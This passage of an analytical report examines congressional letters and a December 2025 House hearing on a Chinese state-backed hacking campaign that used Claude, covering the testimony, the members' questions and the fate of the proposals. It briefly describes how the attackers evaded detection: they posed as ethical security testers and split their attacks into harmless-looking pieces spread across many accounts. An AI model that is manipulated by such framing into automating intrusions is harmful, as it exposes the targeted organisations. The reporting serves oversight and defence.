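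They took both points from Anthropic's report and exaggerated one of them. The letter says that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of "the operation" with no human involvement, but the report gives that figure only for the tactical work. A press release from Senator Hassan's office, *Senators Hassan, Ernst Sound Alarm on Chinese AI-Enabled Hackers*, also calls the campaign the first known cyberattack with minimal human intervention, without saying that this was Anthropic's assessment.

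Cairncross's office did not immediately comment when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the letter, and no published reply has come to light. The office may have answered privately, perhaps in a classified briefing. But the letter produced no public answer about when the government had heard about the campaign or what it had done. House members wrote to Cairncross about AI and hacking in May 2026.

### Anthropic at a Senate hearing on China

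Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, discussed the campaign in written testimony to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December, the day of the Hassan–Ernst letter. The hearing was about competition with China over AI, and most of his statement was about limiting China's access to advanced computer chips. Axios had expected the House hearing to be the first time an Anthropic executive appeared before Congress about the campaign.

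In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) cited the campaign as evidence that AI's national security risks were no longer speculative. He repeated the 80 to 90 percent figure and the corrected wording about the attack's speed. He called the case "a harbinger, not an anomaly" and argued that China would gain a great advantage in military and intelligence work if it caught up with the United States in AI. He offered no new facts about the victims, the evidence against China or Anthropic's contacts with federal agencies.

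Chhabra recommended stronger controls on AI chips and on the equipment used to make them. These would not have stopped the campaign, because the hackers used a model run by an American company and did not need advanced chips of their own. Chip controls might still make it harder for China to build models as capable as Claude, which would matter if American companies became better at keeping Chinese hackers out. This is a reasonable argument for the controls, but it depends on predictions about future models, and the September campaign does little to support it.

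Another of his proposals, that Congress and the administration consider restricting access to frontier models for companies based in China, was more relevant to the case. Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that were majority-owned by firms based there. The hackers got access to Claude anyway. A law could make other developers adopt similar bans, but a state-sponsored group can lie about who it is, so keeping it out would also require better checks on customers.

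Anthropic had a commercial interest in these proposals too, since chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors, though Chhabra pointed out that the company had also put national security ahead of short-term profit by turning away Chinese-owned customers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* links the testimony to Anthropic's efforts to show that it agreed with the Trump administration on AI after Sacks's criticism. Chhabra, a former Biden official, told the senators that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to extend America's lead.

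Many of the senators already agreed with him about chips. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that members of both parties at the hearing wanted to do more to stop China from catching up. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called computing power China's chief weakness in AI. His opening remarks, published in the Office of Senator Coons' *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*, do not mention the Claude campaign. Two days later he and the chairman, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, introduced a bill to write into law the administration's existing limits on chip sales to China, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the limits would last 30 months.

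There is no clear evidence that the disclosure led to the hearing or the bill, though the timing might suggest it. The United States had already been restricting chip exports to China for years. No member of Congress is known to have publicly called for tighter chip limits because of the campaign, although such a statement may exist. There is also no other known letter or Senate hearing from that winter that the disclosure clearly prompted.

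### The House and Senate letters compared

| | House letters, 26 November 2025 | Senate letter, 2 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The chief executives of Anthropic, Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange | National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
| Signers | Three Republican chairmen: Garbarino, Ogles and Brecheen | One Democrat and one Republican: Hassan and Ernst |
| Request | Testify on 17 December and confirm by 3 December | Answer six questions by 9 January 2026 |
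| Legal force | None, though Garbarino could have followed up with a subpoena | None |
| Result | The hearing took place; Zervigon attended, while Anthropic and Google sent other employees | No published reply has come to light |

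## What the witnesses said on 17 December 2025

The two subcommittees met for about two and a half hours that morning, with a break for members to vote. The hearing's title listed quantum computing and cloud services alongside AI. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's transcript, Ogles, who presided, did not mention Anthropic or Claude in his opening statement, although Brecheen did. LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that the members had no concrete legislative proposals to discuss.

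### The panel

| Witness | Position | Place on the panel | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team, Anthropic | Replaced Dario Amodei | Anthropic sells AI models, including to security companies |
| Royal Hansen | Vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, Google | Replaced Thomas Kurian | Google sells AI models, cloud services and security products |
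| Eddy Zervigon | Chief executive, Quantum Xchange | Came as invited | His company sells quantum-resistant encryption |
| Michael Coates | Founding partner, Seven Hill Ventures | Not among the recipients of the November letters | His firm invests in cybersecurity start-ups |

All four witnesses testified under oath, so Graham risked prosecution for perjury if he knowingly misled the members about the campaign. He was well qualified to discuss what AI models can do, since his team tests them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and acting without supervision. But Anthropic's threat intelligence team had run the investigation, and Graham had less authority than Amodei to make commitments for the company. Hansen secured Google's own systems, while Kurian ran the cloud business that the chairmen had wanted to ask about. No member mentioned during the hearing that Graham and Hansen were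 testifying in place of Amodei and Kurian.

Coates, a former head of information security at Twitter, was the only witness who did not work for a technology company. However, Coates (2025) declared on a House disclosure form that he had a fiduciary role in the company behind his firm's investment fund. He stood to gain if organisations spent more on cyber defence.

Nobody from the government testified, so members had no federal witness to ask when Anthropic had alerted the government or what the government had done next. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the full committee, wrote in a statement for the record that he hoped CISA officials would appear soon.

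### What Graham added to Anthropic's report

Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the hackers' "first confirmed offensive activity". The company had previously said only that it noticed them in mid-September, so the first confirmed attacks probably came in early September. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic took another ten days to investigate and ban the accounts. The hackers may therefore have had more than three weeks to work, plus any time before the first confirmed attacks.

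An automated system flagged the hackers' activity, and people then investigated. Graham said that Anthropic used classifiers, programs that separate suspicious activity from ordinary use, and YARA rules, which identify known patterns in malicious code. He did not say which system had detected the hackers or what had triggered it.

Graham explained how the attackers had avoided detection. In some cases they told Claude they were doing ethical security tests. They opened many accounts and gave separate copies of the model small pieces of the attacks, most of which looked harmless on their own. They also sent their traffic through a network that hid its origin. A safeguard that checks each conversation separately would easily miss an attack like this, so a developer also has to connect activity across accounts. Graham said Anthropic had improved its classifiers and was researching ways to investigate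 operations spread over many accounts.

In his written statement, he also explained Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 percent more clearly, as the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude had automated. In the remaining tasks, people reviewed Claude's output or directed it. But in his oral statement he called the estimate a share of the "work that previously required humans to do", which could mean labour saved. The two measures could differ widely, because some tasks take a person far longer than others.

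Graham gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, had already given a similar figure. If Claude replaced ten members of an eleven-person group, its share was about 91 percent, close to the top of Anthropic's range. This only weakly supports that range, since both estimates probably came from the same records. The team estimate also seems to leave out the people who built the attack framework.

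Graham linked the hackers to China on much the same grounds as Klein, citing their infrastructure, targets and working hours. He added that they stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off. Working hours alone are weak evidence, because several other places share China's time zone and hackers can choose when to work. Holidays narrow the possibilities more, but China had no national holiday in September 2025. The nearest ones were in early June and early October, so Anthropic must have drawn on activity outside the weeks when Graham said the campaign took place. He did not say when that activity occurred.

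Several of his other statements cleared up earlier confusion:

- The hackers had not broken into Anthropic or altered Claude.
- They had probably chosen Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.
- The partners that received Anthropic's technical indicators included other frontier AI developers.

Graham also described a broader trend. In his team's tests, models could not complete most basic hacking tasks in 2023. They began to do so reliably in 2024, and in 2025 they began to beat people in some competitions. The tests were Anthropic's own, but Coates cited outside research that supported this trend. In a Stanford study of a live network, an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional security testers, and 82 percent of the weaknesses it reported were real.

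### Graham's three proposals

Graham wanted federal experts to test new models quickly for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking. He asked Congress to write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre. Anthropic had a voluntary agreement with CAISI and, according to Graham's House disclosure form, a similar one with Britain's AI Security Institute. He argued that federal testers had an advantage because they could draw on sensitive information about cyber threats. He also said the tests helped Anthropic launch its products faster and with more confidence.

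His written statement proposed "light-touch" transparency standards for the largest AI developers alongside testing. These developers would disclose how they assess and reduce national security risks, how they test their models, and the results. Anthropic had published its own version of these standards in July.

**Threat intelligence.** Graham wanted stronger channels for AI developers and the government to exchange signs of misuse. He wanted them modeled on the system already used in critical infrastructure, where companies in a sector such as energy or finance share information about attacks. He also wanted the government to identify the infrastructure that most needed protection.

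Graham directed his proposal on tools for defenders mainly at industry. He wanted AI companies to make their models more useful for cyber defence and get them to the people who protect networks. Anthropic had already supplied its models to many of the world's largest cybersecurity companies and released a tool that checks software for weaknesses and suggests repairs.

Graham again made three recommendations when he answered a written question after the hearing, but he replaced the one about tools for defenders with one about export controls on advanced chips. He called those controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

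### His case for keeping chips from China

Tarun Chhabra had told senators two weeks earlier that the campaign showed how much China would gain from better AI. Graham went further, arguing that export controls had already helped in this case. He said that limiting China's access to advanced chips had kept Chinese developers from matching the best American models, so the hackers had to use Claude, where Anthropic could detect them, stop them and warn others. He wrote that "we simply won't see the attacks coming" if China has equally good models, because American companies would lose their view of its operations.

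The hackers plausibly lacked an equally good alternative, since they accepted the risk of using a product that an American company monitored. But Graham offered no evidence that chip controls were the main reason they lacked one. Even if he was right, the advantage might not last, because hackers only need a model that is good enough for the job. Graham himself wrote that many existing models could soon be able to conduct such an attack.

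The argument was also politically awkward because President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Graham did not mention that decision when he warned against relaxing export controls, and he praised the administration's other work on AI.

Brecheen said in his opening statement that hackers would find other ways to get this technology even if American companies had safeguards. CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* wrongly attributes this remark to Graham, which makes Anthropic's witness sound much more pessimistic about safeguards than he was.

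### Faster attacks and automated defence

Hansen described a different kind of AI-assisted hacking. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, Hansen (2025) wrote that state-backed hackers had until recently used AI mostly for routine work such as research and troubleshooting. Over the past year, Google had found malicious programs that use a language model while running, either to write new commands or to disguise their own code. This could help them get past security software that looks for familiar code. Hansen wrote that hackers were "experimenting" with these programs in active operations, but in the hearing he said they were "deploying" them. Both times he called the development still nascent.

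Hansen thought AI could help defenders even more. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and automation could make that task manageable. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for unknown flaws in software, had found one that attackers already knew about and planned to use, and Google reported it in time for it to be fixed. Another Google agent, CodeMender, writes fixes and checks that they work. Hansen expected CodeMender to be the most significant security advance in many years, though he was describing his own company's product.

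Hansen recommended voluntary standards to make AI systems themselves safer, with no penalty for companies that ignored them. Google had published the Secure AI Framework, a set of security practices that it had recently extended to AI agents. It had also helped found an industry coalition to develop shared methods and tools.

Coates argued that AI was reducing the time, cost and skill needed for an attack, rather than creating new kinds of threat. He said hospitals, schools and small businesses could soon face attacks as sophisticated as those previously aimed only at the most important targets. He cited a 2025 Verizon report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the weaknesses in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Attackers could begin mass exploitation of weaknesses on CISA's list of known dangers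 in a median of five days. Many defenders were therefore already too slow before AI agents became common.

Coates's recommendations included more automated defence, software with security built in from the start, and clear, consistent regulation. His most specific proposal was to require software suppliers to disclose which AI models their products contain and where those models come from. He worried about American companies building Chinese models into their software.

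Zervigon wanted Congress to pay for a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, starting with the networks that carry the most sensitive government data. That may be a good idea, but the hackers who used Claude got in through stolen passwords and ordinary software weaknesses, which better encryption would not have fixed.

### Where the witnesses agreed

All four witnesses thought AI could make attacks faster and that companies and the government needed to work together. Graham, Hansen and Coates wanted more sharing of threat information and more use of AI in defence. Hansen and Coates also supported a long-term renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law. None of the four asked Congress to require AI developers to report misuse.

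The emphasis on information sharing frustrated Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, he argued that the witnesses had proposed better coordination between people in response to attacks that move at machine speed. He wanted defenders to use AI systems that detect and respond to attacks just as quickly, and to have legal protection when they do so in good faith.

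Lee is right that a warning passed between people may come too late in a fast attack. But he exaggerated the speed of this campaign by repeating the figure of "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic had corrected a month earlier. He also described all the targets as American, which Graham had not said. The operation lasted days or weeks and stopped at several points for human approval, so even a warning that took a day could have helped.

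Lee also noted that hackers can prepare much of an attack inside an AI company's systems, where the target's security staff cannot see it. This strengthens the case for sharing, because the AI company may then be the only one able to warn the target.

### How the proposals fit the campaign

| Proposal | Likely effect on this campaign | Who could benefit commercially | What AI developers would have to do |
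|---|---|---|---|
| Put CAISI into law | Small | Developers that already work with it | Nothing, if testing stayed voluntary |
| Transparency standards | Small | Developers that already publish this information | Disclose their tests and safeguards, if Congress made the standards binding |
| Threat-intelligence channels | Might have exposed or stopped the hackers sooner | AI developers and security companies | Nothing, if sharing stayed voluntary |
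| AI tools for defenders | Might have prevented some break-ins | Anthropic, Google and security start-ups | Nothing |
| Chip export controls | None directly | American developers with Chinese competitors | Nothing; the limits fall on chip exporters |
| Google's voluntary standards | Unclear | Google, which wrote the framework | Nothing |
| Disclosure of AI models in software | None | Developers of models that buyers trust | Give software suppliers information about their models |
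| Quantum-resistant encryption | None | Quantum Xchange and other suppliers | Nothing |

Threat-intelligence channels had the best chance of exposing the hackers early, provided that Anthropic received information as well as shared it. Klein had said that the group's infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese hackers. If federal agencies or security companies already knew about that infrastructure, they might have helped Anthropic spot the accounts before the first attack. Anthropic could share useful information only after it had noticed something, but other developers could then have looked for the same group among their customers, and targets could have checked their networks.

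The case for testing is weaker here. A test can show that a model can break into a network, but not that a particular customer is lying about being a security tester. A worrying result might have led Anthropic to monitor hacking-related use more closely. But Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, and Graham did not say whether the centre had tested the version of Claude that the hackers used. Putting CAISI into law could still be worthwhile because it would help the government understand what the next models can do.

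Better tools could have helped defenders fix some of the software weaknesses that Claude found. They would have helped less where the hackers already had stolen passwords, unless the tools could also spot suspicious logins.

Any of these proposals could be right despite the commercial interests involved. Anthropic would profit from selling AI to defenders, but defenders may well need it. Chip controls are harder to judge, because Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition while chipmakers lost sales, and Graham's evidence that the controls had helped was thin. Members could have tested his argument by inviting a chipmaker or an independent export-control specialist.

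Anthropic could have shortened the campaign most directly by connecting the suspicious accounts sooner or checking more carefully who was using them. Graham said the company was improving its detection, but no witness proposed requiring such improvements. Transparency standards came closest to binding developers, but would have required them only to describe their safeguards. A developer could comply and still miss a group that spread its work across many accounts.

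## What members asked and what stayed unanswered

Thirteen members attended the hearing and eight asked questions, four from each party. Axios had reported that the hearing would be about how Chinese state actors used Claude Code, but only about one question in eight concerned that campaign. The five who asked nothing aloud included Eric Swalwell of California, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee. The attendance list does not show how long each member stayed.

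### A count of the questions

The official transcript from the House Homeland Security Committee contains 46 oral questions, counting each distinct request for a fact or an opinion once, even if the member reworded it or put it to several witnesses. The total excludes rhetorical questions, checks on names and open invitations to add a comment. Questions that could fit two subjects are sorted by their answers. Another reader might sort a few differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

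| Subject | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and allies | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The campaign itself | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Quantum computing and encryption | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Which part of government sees such incidents or leads the response | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Immigration | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Chip exports | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Energy and data centres | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rules for developers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
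| Other, such as AI in cyber defence, cloud computing and education | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 22 | 46 |

### Why detection took two weeks

Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked the most direct questions about the campaign: why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice it, and how the company could catch a similar attack sooner. Graham answered the first question by repeating how the hackers had avoided detection. He did not answer the second, although he mentioned in his written statement that Anthropic was prototyping early-detection systems for autonomous attacks. No member asked how well the prototypes worked.

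Magaziner suggested that a request to find one's own weaknesses should immediately raise a flag. Security staff make that request every day, so flagging each one would produce many false alarms. A more useful question might have been how Anthropic checks that a customer who claims to be testing a network has the owner's permission.

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or a program had found the attack. When Graham said both, Luttrell asked what would happen once AI removed people from the process, since Anthropic had needed people this time. Graham said he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI for detection but did not explain what would happen if the AI missed something. Hansen gave a more concrete answer, saying that Google had used earlier forms of AI for almost a decade to protect Gmail, its app store and its browser without human involvement. Those products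 have so many users that the same kinds of abuse recur constantly, but a spying campaign against 30 targets gives an automated system much less to learn from.

Luttrell also asked whether the hackers were still "sleeping inside the program" and watching Anthropic fix the problem. Graham pointed out that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic, and Luttrell apologised. Graham then said that sophisticated attackers were preparing to exploit the next model. Lee later wrote that Graham had confirmed Luttrell's fear, but Graham had corrected it. A better version of Luttrell's question would have been whether the hackers were still inside a victim's network. They could still have been there, because in one of Anthropic's own examples Claude had set up a hidden account inside a victim's network.

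The official transcript of this exchange wrongly shows Graham agreeing that his company makes Gemini, which is Google's model. Rev's time-stamped commercial transcript, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, correctly attributes that reply to Hansen.

### Who in government knew

Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked Graham what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see when someone misuses an AI tool in a cyberattack. Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics, and that companies and the government should have ways to share information. His answer took 17 seconds by Rev's time stamps. Strong replied "Absolutely" and then asked Hansen about cloud computing.

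Brecheen asked which division of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, because he wanted to thank the people involved. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. The printed record contains no follow-up, though Anthropic may have sent one privately.

Jacob Klein, whose team had investigated the campaign, could probably have supplied these details. Brecheen had assumed that some part of the department had helped, but it was still unclear after Graham's answers whether any had. Anthropic's report had mentioned only unnamed "authorities". In his written statement, Graham said the company had been able to share information about the threat with the US government, but he gave no date and named no agency.

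Luttrell asked Zervigon and Hansen whom in government they dealt with about communications networks, including undersea cables, rather than AI. He understood that the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments all had some responsibility for these networks, but said he could not find anybody "running point". Zervigon praised Customs and Border Protection, which was working with his company on new encryption. Hansen said Google worked with all three departments and others. Neither witness named a lead agency or mentioned the National Cyber Director, whose office exists to coordinate this kind of work.

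Republicans asked all four questions in this group. They came closer than the Democrats to examining how the Trump administration had handled the campaign, but none of them pressed further when a witness could not answer.

### What regulation was needed

At the end of his time, Magaziner asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails, and said the country should surely set some baseline standards. Hansen pointed to Google's Secure AI Framework and its industry coalition, which is a voluntary programme rather than regulation.

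Hansen spoke for 18 seconds before Magaziner's five minutes ran out. Magaziner had spent more than half of that time on chip exports. Graham could have answered differently, since his written statement recommended transparency standards for the largest developers, but he did not speak.

LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Coates about the risks of letting AI develop unregulated. She raised a recent executive order by President Trump, which she said would overturn state AI rules that the administration considered burdensome. Coates said he wanted clear rules and transparency but warned that a patchwork of state regulations could hold companies back. He did not name any risks of leaving AI unregulated. Ogles said he hoped there would be time to come back to the regulatory landscape, but he asked nothing more about it, even though he ran the last part of the hearing as an open conversation.

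Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, asked what Congress should do about bias in AI models used for security. Coates had just described research by the security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that writes less secure code when a request mentions topics the Chinese government dislikes. Lee reports that the share of vulnerable code rose from 19 percent to 27.2 percent when the request mentioned Tibet. Coates repeated his proposal that software suppliers disclose which models they use.

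Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, went further in a written statement, calling for limits on the government's use of AI and for developers to restrict what their customers could do with it. She was concerned about surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security, including facial recognition and social media monitoring, rather than foreign hackers. But a duty to restrict harmful uses could also have applied to Anthropic's customers. Ramirez was on the attendance list but did not question the witnesses about such a duty.

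### How the parties differed

Only Democrats asked about chips. Shri Thanedar of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee, accused Trump of letting Nvidia sell chips to China to please a donor. Thanedar asked Graham how the chips would help China's AI developers. Graham said that with similar computing power, those developers could train models as good at hacking as American ones, or better.

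Magaziner invited the witnesses and his colleagues to defend the chip sale, and nobody did. Coates said he shared Magaziner's concern because American companies cannot put safeguards on Chinese models. Ogles was the only Republican to bring up the chips. Near the end, he called the issue "a pause moment" for deciding what to share and what to hold back, and said it was probably not a conversation for that setting. His caution suggests some Republicans had doubts about the sale, but the others' silence does not show what they thought.

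The Democrats' complaints about staff cuts appeared only in their written statements. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, Thompson (2025) wrote that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year and accused the administration of trying to illegally fire the agency's stakeholder engagement staff, who work with private companies. James Walkinshaw of Virginia criticised the loss of engineers, data scientists and AI specialists across the government.

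These cuts were relevant to the witnesses' favourite proposal. If Anthropic and Google shared more information with CISA, the agency would need staff to receive it and act on it. No Democrat asked Graham or Hansen whether their usual contacts at CISA still worked there.

Thanedar used the rest of his first turn to ask about immigration. He had come from India at 24, earned a doctorate in chemistry and started several companies, and he argued that the technology industry depends on skilled immigrants. Graham said his team needed to hire the best people from around the world. Hansen offered to pass the question to Google's human resources department. Thanedar did not ask about the campaign in either turn.

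Republicans spoke more about China's ambitions and about working with industry. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats, Human Trafficking* (2025), a press release issued five days later, quotes three exchanges from the hearing. Hansen urged defenders to use AI and said that moving to the cloud was helping to fix problems with old software, and Graham called for faster sharing of threat intelligence. The release is selective, as party press releases naturally are. It omits everything the Democrats asked and both of the questions about Homeland Security that Graham could not answer, so anyone relying on it would not learn that the witnesses had left questions unanswered.

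Members of both parties supported information sharing. Thanedar wanted a ten-year renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law, and Brecheen wanted the government to pass on warnings sooner. The answers were mostly general. When Carter asked whether sharing was happening fast enough, Graham said it "should always happen faster and more". Nobody asked him what Anthropic had been unable to share in September, or which existing channel had been too slow.

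### Quantum computers and power supplies

Ogles asked how long it would take America's nearest adversary to build a quantum computer capable of breaking today's encryption. Zervigon would not guess, but he said organisations should act before anyone knows the date. If such a computer is five years away, he said, any stolen data that must stay secret for longer than that is already at risk. The exchange had little to do with how the hackers used Claude.

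Luttrell spent his second turn on electricity. He predicted that new data centres would overwhelm the Texas grid within about two years and asked whether the companies could use less power. Hansen mentioned investment in fusion and more efficient chips. McIver and Strong had already asked about data centres. These are serious subjects for Congress, but they left members less time to ask about the incident that had prompted the committee to invite Anthropic.

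### Who the hackers attacked

Magaziner began by saying that the Chinese government had just launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", then said it was against "U.S. organizations". Ogles later called the campaign an intentional attack to undermine the United States and the West.

The witnesses' written statements disagreed about where the targets were. Coates placed them across the United States, while Graham wrote of foreign governments and global companies. In its letter to Amodei, the House Homeland Security Committee had been more careful than Magaziner and Ogles and gave no locations. LaCasse wrote of about 30 "global organizations".

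Nobody at the hearing pointed out the conflict. Graham spoke after both Magaziner and Ogles and corrected neither. He may have thought it unwise to contradict the chairman, or he may have known that some of the companies were American. Members could have settled the matter by asking him how many of the targets were in the United States. He might have declined to answer in public, but he could hardly have claimed that the number alone would identify a victim.

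Magaziner argued that the United States should not sell advanced chips to a country that had just attacked American organisations. That argument depends on his description of the victims as American. If they were all foreign, there would still be a case for withholding the chips, but it would rest on the risk that China could later use better AI against American targets.

Members also understated how much people had done. Brecheen said in his opening statement that the campaign showed attacks were possible with "little to no human interaction". Graham estimated that people had done 10 to 20 percent of the tasks.

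### What members admitted they did not know

Several members admitted that they lacked expertise. Brecheen said that many of them felt "really unqualified to be in these discussions", and later called the hearing an exploratory exercise for non-experts. Magaziner described himself as a layperson. Luttrell said he did not know how companies and federal departments divided responsibility for protecting communications networks. He also doubted that Congress could regulate AI at all, because the technology was moving too fast.

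Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), published the same day, reports that lawmakers from both parties were still working out how regulation of AI threats would work. Axios called this typical of Congress, which had been trying to pass a federal privacy law since 2018.

When members admitted that they didn't understand something, the witnesses could correct mistakes such as Luttrell's. But it also made members more dependent on those witnesses, three of whom worked for companies with products to sell. Brecheen, for example, gave Zervigon and Coates about 20 seconds between them to raise whatever they thought was important.

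The biggest omissions, however, were questions that required no understanding of AI agents, such as when Anthropic had contacted the government.

### Questions that nobody asked

| Question | The closest anyone came | Who could probably have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the victims, and how many were American? | Magaziner and Ogles described an attack on the United States | Anthropic, perhaps only in private |
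| When did Anthropic tell the government, and which agency? | Brecheen asked which Homeland Security division to thank | Anthropic or the agency |
| What did the government do in response? | Strong asked what Homeland Security and CISA can see | CISA or the FBI |
| Did the hackers still have access to any victim's network? | Luttrell asked whether they were inside "the program" | The victims |
| What did the figure of 80 to 90 percent measure? | Brecheen repeated the figure in a question to Hansen | Graham |
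| Did US intelligence agencies agree that China was responsible? | Nobody came close | Intelligence agencies, probably in a closed session |
| Should developers have to report serious misuse? | Magaziner asked what regulation was needed | Any of the witnesses could have given an opinion |

Some of these questions were already in the letter that Hassan and Ernst (2025) had sent two weeks earlier. A House member could have asked Graham the senators' questions about notification and the agencies involved, and requested a written reply if he did not know the answers.

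The question about a duty to report would have been the most useful for writing a law. All the witnesses supported cooperation with the government, but Congress did not need to change the law for a company already willing to share. It needed to know whether developers would accept such a duty, what misuse it should cover and how quickly they could comply. Graham could have drawn on the September case, which Anthropic took ten days to investigate. A deadline of a day or two might have produced an early warning that lacked many details, while a longer one could have left other targets exposed.

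Members may have had good reasons to keep subjects such as the victims' names and the evidence about China out of a public hearing. But those reasons did not apply to the date of Anthropic's first call to the government, or to whether developers should have to make such a call.

### The case for an exploratory hearing

A first hearing does not have to settle every question. The members were not considering a bill, and Ogles described the session as the beginning of a very large conversation. A hostile hearing could also have discouraged other companies from disclosing misuse.

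Members also got information they could use later. Graham confirmed under oath how long detection had taken and how the hackers had delayed it. Strong, Brecheen and Luttrell learned that the witnesses could not explain which part of the government was in charge, so members would need to ask the government itself.

The committee returned to the subject. CyberScoop reported that its members later had a closed briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI. At another closed briefing, lawmakers asked whether the federal government was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and where CISA stood. On 4 June 2026 the cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models, AI agents and coding tools (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). These meetings suggest that the December hearing helped keep members interested, although the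 newer models were reason enough to meet again.

This defence works well if the hearing was meant to introduce members to a new problem, but less well if it was meant to find out what had happened in September. Short factual questions would not have spoiled an exploratory discussion, and Ogles had a good opportunity to ask several near the end, when few members remained and he dropped some of the formality. He asked instead about quantum computing, stored personal data, weak points in Google's systems and cooperation with allies.

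### The questions for the record

Members could still have asked about the unanswered points in writing afterwards, but only Walkinshaw's written questions appear in the printed record. He had attended without asking anything aloud, and he sent seven questions: one to Graham, three to Hansen, one to Zervigon and two to Coates. Four were about quantum computing and three about the cloud. None was about the campaign or the staff cuts he had criticised in his statement.

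The timing may have discouraged other members, since the committee's deadline of 10 business days ran through the Christmas holidays. The process was also slow afterwards, as Zervigon's reply refers to a committee letter dated 12 February 2026, eight weeks after the hearing.

Walkinshaw asked broad questions, and the witnesses could answer most of them by restating their positions. When he asked Hansen how cloud computing helps with security, Hansen described Google Cloud's security features, including its encryption and its own security chips. Zervigon again asked for money and faster deadlines to replace old encryption. He also warned that different suppliers' versions of the new encryption might not work together, which he had not mentioned in his testimony. He wanted the committee to push for compatibility.

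Walkinshaw asked Coates how quantum computing could help the economy and how the government could make sure ordinary people benefited. Coates recommended that the government use its purchasing power to speed up the move to new encryption and warned against deliberately weakening encryption for any purpose.

Walkinshaw asked Graham how to keep AI models safe as the industry moves from today's chips to quantum computing. Graham brought up the Chinese campaign himself, as evidence that Congress should create formal channels for AI developers and the government to share threat intelligence. He did not say which channel Anthropic had used in September, and Walkinshaw had not asked.

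## What became of the proposals made at the hearing

By early December 2026, Congress had acted on little of what the witnesses asked for. It had renewed the 2015 information-sharing law twice since the hearing, each time for only a few months, and had set aside up to $10 million for CAISI but had not established the centre in law. No law stopping the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is known to have passed. Most of these efforts had started before Anthropic disclosed the campaign, and no sponsor is known to have cited the campaign as the reason for a bill. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire.

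### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

A company that finds signs of hackers in its records has several reasons not to share them. A customer might sue the company over the data it shares, and competitors that exchange information might face an antitrust case. Documents sent to a federal agency might become public under freedom-of-information law, and sharing a lawyer's analysis might make it available to the other side in a lawsuit.

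The law reduces all of these risks for companies that follow its rules. It limits their liability, including under antitrust law, when they share information with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. Other provisions restrict how regulators can use the information and authorise companies to monitor networks for threats.

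Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and since that term ended it has depended on temporary funding bills.

| Date | What happened to the law |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ended |
| November 2025 | Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extended it until 11 December 2026 |

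The January gap lasted only four days. Congress backdated the February renewal to the original expiry in September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so companies that had shared information during either gap regained their protection. But a company deciding whether to share during a gap could not count on Congress to backdate a renewal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that repeated lapses and short renewals made it hard for companies to plan.

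Anthropic may have faced this problem in the 2025 case. Its ten-day investigation ended at about the time the law first lapsed. Anything it sent to partners in October lacked the law's protection. It is unclear whether this delayed any warnings.

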